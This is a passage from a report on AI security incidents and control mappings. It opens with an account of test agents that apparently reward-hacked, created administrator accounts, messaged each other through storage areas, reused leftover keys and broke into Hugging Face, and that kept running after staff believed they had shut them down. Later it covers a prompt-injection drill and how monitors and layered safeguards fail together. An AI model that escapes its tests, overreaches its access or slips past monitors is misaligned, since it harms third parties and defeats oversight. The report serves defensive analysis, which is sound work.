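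One reason is that the repair did not change what the agents were trying to do, and rebuilding a server cannot fix a cause that lies in the tasks or the model's weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made the model more likely to look for a way out.

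Information about the problem also didn't reach the people who needed it. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not understand its significance. They wiped the board as a side effect of rebuilding the service, then restarted the same kind of test.

The second response went much further. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It also blocked the test from running and cut off outgoing network access. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models, but six days later they found another version still running. Companies have good reason to keep a list of running copies, because they can only shut down the ones they know about.

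Replacing credentials was just as important as stopping the models. Sabin reports that on 19 July a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. Shutting down only the model behind the first attack would have left that material for others to use.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because language models sorting its security alerts had connected several signals. It closed the route the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told the police. Because the attack took place over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

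Sharing information helped to identify the attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face only as a worried customer. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response and had seen the address of an OpenAI server. The companies made the connection nine days after the break-in began, and neither could have made it as easily alone.

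Early accounts of an attack can be wrong, even from a company that is trying to be open. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face later changed its account to make clear that nobody had hacked the cloud company Modal. The agents had used an unsecured application run by one of Modal's customers. A first notice should separate what investigators have confirmed from what they suspect.

### What OpenAI changed

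OpenAI now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

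This rule addresses the decision of 27 June, when staff had received an alert but nothing required them to stop the test while it was unclear what the alert meant. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, so some false alarms will interrupt expensive work.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and attack them in tests. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, while other work still needed upgrades.

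In August, OpenAI was developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. These help only if someone uses them, and in June the staff on call advised that stopping the test was not necessary. OpenAI was also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert soon enough, but this might not have helped in June, because staff did respond. Halting a test also doesn't remove accounts the agent created or stop programs it left running elsewhere, so staff still have to look for those.

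Investigating what happened can cost more than a small company can afford. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact their report, though METR says the report notes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents, including similar ones at Anthropic, and to investigate what motivated the models in the most serious cases.

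### How little is known about whether response plans work

There is very little evidence that following one of these response plans reduces harm. NIST says its guidance "will help organizations reduce the number and impact of incidents", which is a reasonable expectation but not a measured result. CISA refined the government playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined attack. Such exercises can expose problems like a missing phone number or a confused chain of command, but they can't measure how much a plan would reduce the data a real attacker steals.

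It is unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped to end the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July for reasons it could not explain, and the attack wound down soon afterwards. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but catching the same behaviour again is an easy test because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident.

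A better study would compare similar organisations with and without a tested response plan, and measure how quickly each contained an attack and what it lost. Organisations often write plans after an attack, so the study would have to avoid the distortions that affect simple comparisons of firms' defences.

There is stronger evidence that some individual steps work. A revoked password no longer works, and an assistant without a mail tool cannot send email. The company can check both in a few minutes. Whether staff will notice the attack, choose the right step and take it in time is much less certain, though a drill tests at least part of that.

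### A drill for the support assistant

CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises. The company could run a practical exercise in a morning, using a test copy of its system with invented customers. Beforehand, the organiser plants a misleading instruction in one help page and tells nobody else which page it is.

1. On a Saturday, someone playing a customer writes to the security address to complain that the assistant sent her another person's order history. Time how long it takes for a member of staff to reply.
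2. The person on duty finds the outgoing message in the mail program's log, without asking the assistant what it did.
3. That person switches off the mail tool without waiting for permission, then tries to send a message to make sure it is off. Refunds stay on, within their daily limit.
4. Staff copy the logs, settings and retrieval index to a separate machine before changing anything else.
5. They find the altered help page and list every other conversation in which the assistant received it. If they blame the customer's email instead, the logs probably omit the retrieved text.
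6. They restore the page and restrict who can edit it. They then run the original attack 60 times, a few reworded versions, and a set of ordinary requests.
7. A second person approves turning the mail tool back on, at first only for drafts that staff send themselves.
8. Someone drafts the notices to the affected customers and the data protection authority, and works out when the 72 hours would end.
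9. Within two weeks, staff agree on what to change, with a name and a date for each change. They repeat the drill with the usual person on holiday.

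## Where a control mapping gives false assurance

A control mapping can hide a serious weakness even when a company passes its incident drill. In the support assistant's original table, 12 of the 20 cells contain a "Yes", and every vulnerability has at least two, so a manager who only looked for a "Yes" in each row would think every vulnerability was covered. But the table uses "Yes" both for an update that removes a flaw completely and for a filter that a patient attacker can beat.

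### A mark does not show how strong a control is

Much of the research on this problem concerns ATT&CK, MITRE's older counterpart to ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on ordinary computer systems. Security teams often display its techniques in a grid and colour green the ones their detection rules cover. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes MITRE's new way of measuring how much coverage a green square represents.

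MITRE's researchers divide each technique into implementations, which are distinct ways of carrying it out. For example, an attacker who wants a Windows computer to run a program on a schedule can type a command, write a script or edit the system's settings directly. A rule that detects only the command would miss the edit. In Feffer's example, a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two of them. The technique's square is green because the company has rules for it, but its score under the new measure is 2/8.

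MITRE also scores each detection on robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid setting off the rule, and precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity. A rule that looks for one file name may be very precise, but an attacker can rename the file. A rule that reacts to every scheduled task is harder to avoid, but it will flag the many tasks that staff create for good reasons. MITRE's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study of 144 rules that use Windows security logs, likewise concludes that links to ATT&CK do not reveal the depth or quality of detection.

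A rule can also stop working after someone has entered it in the table. The security company Conifers assessed 14,652 detection rules in use at its customers. *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of the rules in the average organisation needed attention. Some had conditions that could never be true, and others relied on a data source that had stopped sending records. All of them still appeared as deployed on a coverage dashboard. The 47 per cent includes duplicate rules and rules that raise too many alarms, which may still catch an attack, so it is not a failure rate. Conifers recommends AI tools as the remedy, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

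The support assistant could easily have the same problem. Suppose staff rely on a rule that flags a third refund to one customer in a week. If an update to the payment program renames the field that holds the customer's number, the rule may never flag another refund, but the table will still show "Yes" for log review in all five rows.

Some framework designers acknowledge that their links don't show how much a control reduces a risk. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) link 42 controls to about 50 ways in which AI can cause harm. They assume that each linked control has a "non-negligible" effect, whose size depends on the context and on how the organisation implements the control. They offer the links as initial guidance for organisations to refine. A company that copies the links without refining them has only the designers' assumption that each control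 will have some effect.

### The same threat under different labels

Coverage figures are also hard to compare because vendors label the same threat differently. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines the rules of three commercial detection products and of Sigma, a crowdsourced collection, as of October 2022. Rule writers label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it should detect. In a 2020 survey cited in the study, 57 per cent of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their security products worked.

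| Ruleset | Labelled rules | Share of 191 techniques covered | Share covered by high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | No risk score |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | No risk score |

The last column matters because busy analysts are likely to look at high-risk alerts first. For the two products with risk scores, counting only the rules that produce those alerts cuts the apparent coverage by about half.

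Fifty-three of the techniques had no coverage in any of the three commercial products. MITRE or the researchers considered the suggested detection methods ineffective for 21 of these. Another 13 are aimed at systems other than the computers these products monitor. A vendor could therefore raise its coverage figure by adding ineffective rules, and leaving some techniques uncovered may be a sensible choice.

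The researchers then checked whether the three commercial products gave the same threat the same labels. They searched the rules' descriptions for named malware, software flaws and attacker groups, and found 37 threats that at least two products mentioned. For 19 of the 37 threats, no two products shared a label. The labels matched completely for only one of the 37. Overall, products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5 per cent. For the nine threats that all three products mentioned, all three agreed on 4 of 141 labels, or 2.8 per cent.

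In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the behaviour as a way to control the machine, and Splunk as a way to steal data. An analyst could reach different conclusions about the attacker's aim depending on which product raised the alert.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. An attacker group does many things, and two products may detect different ones. Both labels for the lookup program are reasonable, and one member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that such variety could be good. It may be good when experts use the labels to explain an attack, but not for a buyer who compares two products by counting green squares, because the count is meaningful only if both vendors use the labels in the same way.

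The study covers ordinary computers, but AI frameworks have a similar difficulty. SAFE-AI, for example, has separate lists of controls for direct and indirect prompt injection.

### Links that do not chain

Organisations often join mappings together, inferring that control A links to control C because A links to B and B links to C. This inference is correct if all three controls are equal, or if each one is a subset of the next, but it can fail if the controls only overlap.

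Suppose control A requires a scan of all incoming email, control B a scan of all text that reaches the model, and control C a scan of the help pages. A overlaps with B, and B contains C, but A and C do not overlap. A company that mapped A to C through B would record its email scanner as a defence against tampered help pages.

*Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026) tested mappings written by a language model, partly by comparing them with a chain of this kind. The model sorted 20 controls from the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix into the categories of FAIR-CAM. These categories group controls by function, separating those that prevent, detect or respond to losses from those that find and correct faults in other controls and those that help people make decisions.

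Voicu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If 60 per cent of controls belong in one category, a program that always chooses that category will be right 60 per cent of the time but have a kappa of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a human expert | Kappa of 0.847 |
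| Use of categories that exist in FAIR-CAM | No violations of 82 rules |
| Agreement with links derived through a third framework, the CIS Controls | 7 of 11 controls |
| Telling apart a control that assesses a threat and one that resists it | 3 of 8 pairs |
| Same answer after rewording the control | 79% |

A company that ran only the first two tests would probably have approved the mapping. The third test does not show whether the model or the chain was wrong in the four disagreements. Voicu attributes them to ambiguity in how different crosswalks interpret the same control, so the fault may lie in the chain. The sample is also tiny, and with 7 matches out of 11, the true rate of agreement could be from about 31 to 89 per cent.

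The two controls in each of the eight pairs shared most of their vocabulary, but one assessed a threat and the other resisted it. These pairs are more worrying because a model that confuses the two controls could record a monthly test for prompt injection as a control that blocks prompt injection. Voicu expects human reviewers to notice the difference immediately, but gives no human score on the same pairs.

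### Controls that fail together

A row with three marks looks safer than a row with one, but the difference may be small if all three controls miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two safeguards that face the same input. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of attacks that each one misses, and ρ the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

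p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. If each filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Share of attacks that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10% | 100 |

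At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter still reduces the number of missed attacks from 100 to 55, but a company that assumed the filters fail independently would expect only 10 misses.

Two filters' misses can be correlated even if the filters share no code or data, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose a tenth of attacks are so well disguised that each filter misses 91 per cent of them, while each misses only 1 per cent of the rest. Each filter then misses 10 per cent overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, together they miss about 8.3 per cent of all attacks, nearly all of them from the well-disguised tenth.

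In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this effect for controls that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One control was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of controls | Each misses | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
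|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Multiplying their miss rates would have underestimated, almost fivefold, the risk that both miss, but the same calculation was about right for the rules and the judge. Yang could not establish how much of the judges' correlation came from difficult cases and how much from similar ways of judging. Estimates of the share due to difficulty ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on the method.

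Yang also found that a control's own score is a poor guide to what it adds. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent (here counting cases referred to a person as misses), which would look like an improvement in a control mapping. But the extra rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed.

Independence does not help much if a control is weak. The fixed rules missed 52.9 per cent of the cases in an outside collection. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the controls, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang therefore warns against treating the results as evidence of protection from such an attacker.

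Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a system with seven safeguards against adaptive attackers. In every comparison precise enough to judge, combining the results of separately tested safeguards underestimated how often attacks succeeded against the whole system. It also underestimated how often the system would refuse harmless requests, predicting refusals for 60 per cent of a test set when the actual figure was 83 per cent. Both models in the study were small and old, so the figures may not apply to current products, but the reason for testing the whole system still applies.

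Choosing a different supplier for the second control may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so replacing two AI filters with more accurate ones could lower each filter's miss rate while making their misses more correlated. A fixed rule in the mail program complements an AI filter better than a second AI filter does, provided the rule covers the action that matters.

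Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same equipment or account. Three detectors that read the same log will all detect nothing when the log stops. If one administrator password can switch off the filter, restore the mail tool's permissions and delete the logs, anyone who steals it can defeat every control in the row.

### Averages and certificates

Managers often want a single coverage figure for a whole control mapping. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* estimates how well NIST's general security catalogue covers each of the 243 objectives in the AI Controls Matrix. The average estimate is 74.4 per cent.

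| How much of the objective the catalogue covers | Number of objectives | Share of all objectives |
|---|---|---|
| At least 85% | 37 | 15% |
| From 65% to 84% | 161 | 66% |
| From 40% to 64% | 43 | 18% |
| Less than 40% | 2 | 1% |

These percentages are experts' weightings of how far one document's requirements overlap with another's. They do not mean that the catalogue's controls stop 74.4 per cent of attacks. The gaps are also mostly in the parts that concern AI. For security testing, Open Security Architecture credits the catalogue with penetration tests and vulnerability scans, but lists adversarial robustness, model extraction and data poisoning as gaps. A company could meet most of the covered requirements with its ordinary IT programme and do nothing about the attacks that led it to consult an AI framework.

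An unweighted average also gives every objective the same importance. The matrix includes cabling, fire protection and the suspension of encryption keys, which matter in a data centre but have little to do with a malicious email. If the coverage of one vital objective fell from 80 per cent to zero, the average would fall by only a third of a percentage point.

Some reasons given for the links do not fit the objectives. The entry for prompt differentiation cites general software development controls and lists fairness testing and explainability as gaps. The entry for source code management is about monitoring a running system. A reader who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect these errors.

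A company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that some of its customers took 90 per cent coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure". In its own guidance, MITRE warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist or assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough.

A certificate reduces a table even further, to a pass. A buyer can learn from it that an assessor found certain controls in certain systems at a certain time. In Eisenberg and colleagues' framework, for example, a completed set of tasks serves as evidence that an organisation has implemented a control. The evidence for access control includes written policies, settings and logs, which can show that the control exists but not how often an attacker gets past it.

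Suppose a company that sells a prompt injection filter has a security certificate for its offices and data centre. The certificate may be a good reason to trust the company with customers' emails, but it doesn't show how many attacks the filter misses. A buyer should ask which systems the assessor examined, when, and whether anyone tested the product by attacking it. If the certificate covers only the supplier's own network, it belongs in the mapping's row for data theft, not the row for prompt injection.

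### Why mappings are still useful

Without a mapping, each team may describe the same problem in its own words. Virkud and colleagues criticise coverage scores but call ATT&CK "invaluable" for organising attack behaviour that would otherwise seem unrelated. An analyst who sees a technique label on an alert can look up what attackers usually do next, even if another vendor would have labelled it differently.

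Mappings also reveal missing defences. Conifers found that organisations had, on average, some form of coverage for 63 per cent of the threats that their own intelligence had identified as relevant. They could start with the remaining 37 per cent. An empty cell is often more informative than a filled one, because it shows that nobody has even claimed a defence. It can still be a false alarm, since a general control may cover a threat without naming it.

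The third benefit is less duplicated work. Eisenberg and colleagues give the example of one control, a system for documenting AI, that helps meet requirements in the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and an international standard. A company that collects the evidence once can use it for all three. This argument is convincing for documents, but the researchers' main test, which maps the framework to Colorado's law, shows only that the links can be made. It doesn't measure how many hours they save. The researchers work for Credo AI, which develops AI governance products, so they have an interest in the approach.

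These benefits depend on people using the table to find questions and evidence, so they hold even if a filled cell doesn't prove safety.

### Published remedies and their limits

MITRE's remedy is its Detection Coverage Calculator, which scores coverage by assessing which implementations of each technique a company's detection rules can detect, how easily an attacker could avoid the rules, and how well they separate attacks from normal activity. The score would distinguish a technique with two of eight implementations covered from one with all eight covered.

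The score counts only the implementations in MITRE's catalogue, so an attack nobody has described will not lower it. A fraction such as 2/8 also treats all eight as equally important, even if attackers nearly always use one of them. The calculator analyses the written rules, so a rule could still score well after its data source has stopped working. The calculator also covers ATT&CK and mainly Windows logs, and it has no equivalent list of ways to hide instructions in an email to a language model.

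Typed relationships, such as "subset of" and "intersects with", make crosswalks more precise and show which links can safely form a chain. But they relate controls only to each other, not to attacks, and someone still has to choose the right type. Voicu suggests having a qualified analyst independently classify 20 to 30 controls drawn from every category, then adding tests like the eight pairs to find mistakes that good overall agreement can hide.

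Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, tie each score to evidence. An assessor looks in specified files and gives each control a score from 0 (missing) to 3 (strong). Software then combines the scores using the links between techniques and mitigations in MITRE ATLAS. The strength of a mitigation is

min(lowest score among required controls, highest score among alternatives).

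Suppose a mitigation requires both a login, which scores 2, and a rate limit, which scores 0. The company also has excellent monitoring as an alternative, which scores 3. The average is about 1.7, but the formula gives 0 because nothing can make up for the missing rate limit. If that mitigation is essential against a technique, the technique gets the highest feasibility rating.

One study recalculated the results for five open-source AI projects, including vLLM, as if each had raised up to eight controls to the top score. The total risk score fell in every project, for example from 232 to 210 for vLLM. But in all five, at least one attack technique kept the highest feasibility rating, because essential controls outside those eight were still missing. A report that gave only the total would have shown progress and hidden the remaining weaknesses.

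Two assessors who used the method to score the same two projects agreed exactly on only 60 per cent of 30 scores, although 29 of the 30 were within one level. Public code provided evidence for just 15 of the framework's 62 controls, so a company would need its internal records to assess the rest. Huang and colleagues proved that the scoring software behaves consistently, for instance that strengthening a control never raises a technique's feasibility rating, but this does not prove that the links in ATLAS are correct or that a control with a score of 3 will stop an attacker.

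These remedies are useful for deciding which attacks to try and for recording why somebody believed a control would work, but they do not replace an attack on the assembled system.

### Auditing the support assistant's table

The company can now audit its original table. The auditor first splits the column "Restrict the mail tool and cap refunds", because its two controls protect different things. Then, for each "Yes", the auditor asks what the company has evidence for and which attacks remain possible.

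| Vulnerability | Original marks | What the company can support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory flaw in the inference server | 2 | An update removes each named flaw, once staff have checked the installed version. Logs may reveal a break-in | Flaws that have no update yet |
| Theft of customers' correspondence | 3 | The mail tool can reply only to the sender. Updates close known ways into the server | Replies that contain another customer's records. Copies in backups, logs and the search index |
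| Backdoor in the downloaded model | 2 | The payment program limits unapproved refunds to $100 a day. The mail tool cannot write to a new address | The backdoor itself, and false answers |
| Prompt injection in a customer's email | 3 | The same limits on refunds and mail apply. The filter stops some known attacks | Attackers who adapt, and attachments if the filter reads only the body of the email |
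| Agent with too many permissions | 2 | Staff have restricted two tools. Logs show which other permissions the assistant never uses | Permissions that nobody has listed |

The most serious gap is in the row for customers' correspondence. The mail tool can reply only to the sender, which prevents the assistant from forwarding correspondence to anyone else. But if an attacker wrote the email, the reply goes to the attacker. An assistant that can look up every customer's records could include another customer's order history in that reply, and the rule would allow the mail tool to send it.

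Limiting the search program to the confirmed customer's records would prevent this, but the original table has no column for that control. The three marks in the row were accurate, since each marked control reduces some risk of theft, but none of those controls prevents this kind of theft.

The auditor also checks for shared failures by crossing out one control at a time. Without the log, all five rows lose their means of detection, so staff need an alert for when records stop arriving. Without the limits on mail and refunds, the rows for backdoors and excessive permissions have only log review left, which doesn't prevent attacks. The company should therefore enforce the two limits in separate programs, and give neither the assistant nor any single staff account the power to change both.

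Each remaining entry then gets a test, a date and the name of the person responsible. For the inference server, the test checks the version number. For refunds, staff use the test copy to request $21 without approval, then several smaller refunds that total more than $100, and confirm that the payment program rejects whatever exceeds either limit. For correspondence, a tester poses as one invented customer and asks for another's order history. The auditor checks what the search program returned as well as the assistant's answer, because a model that refuses the request may still have received the records and could reveal them later.

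If the search program returns the other customer's records, the row stays open, and the company should switch off automatic replies that use customer records until somebody fixes the fault.
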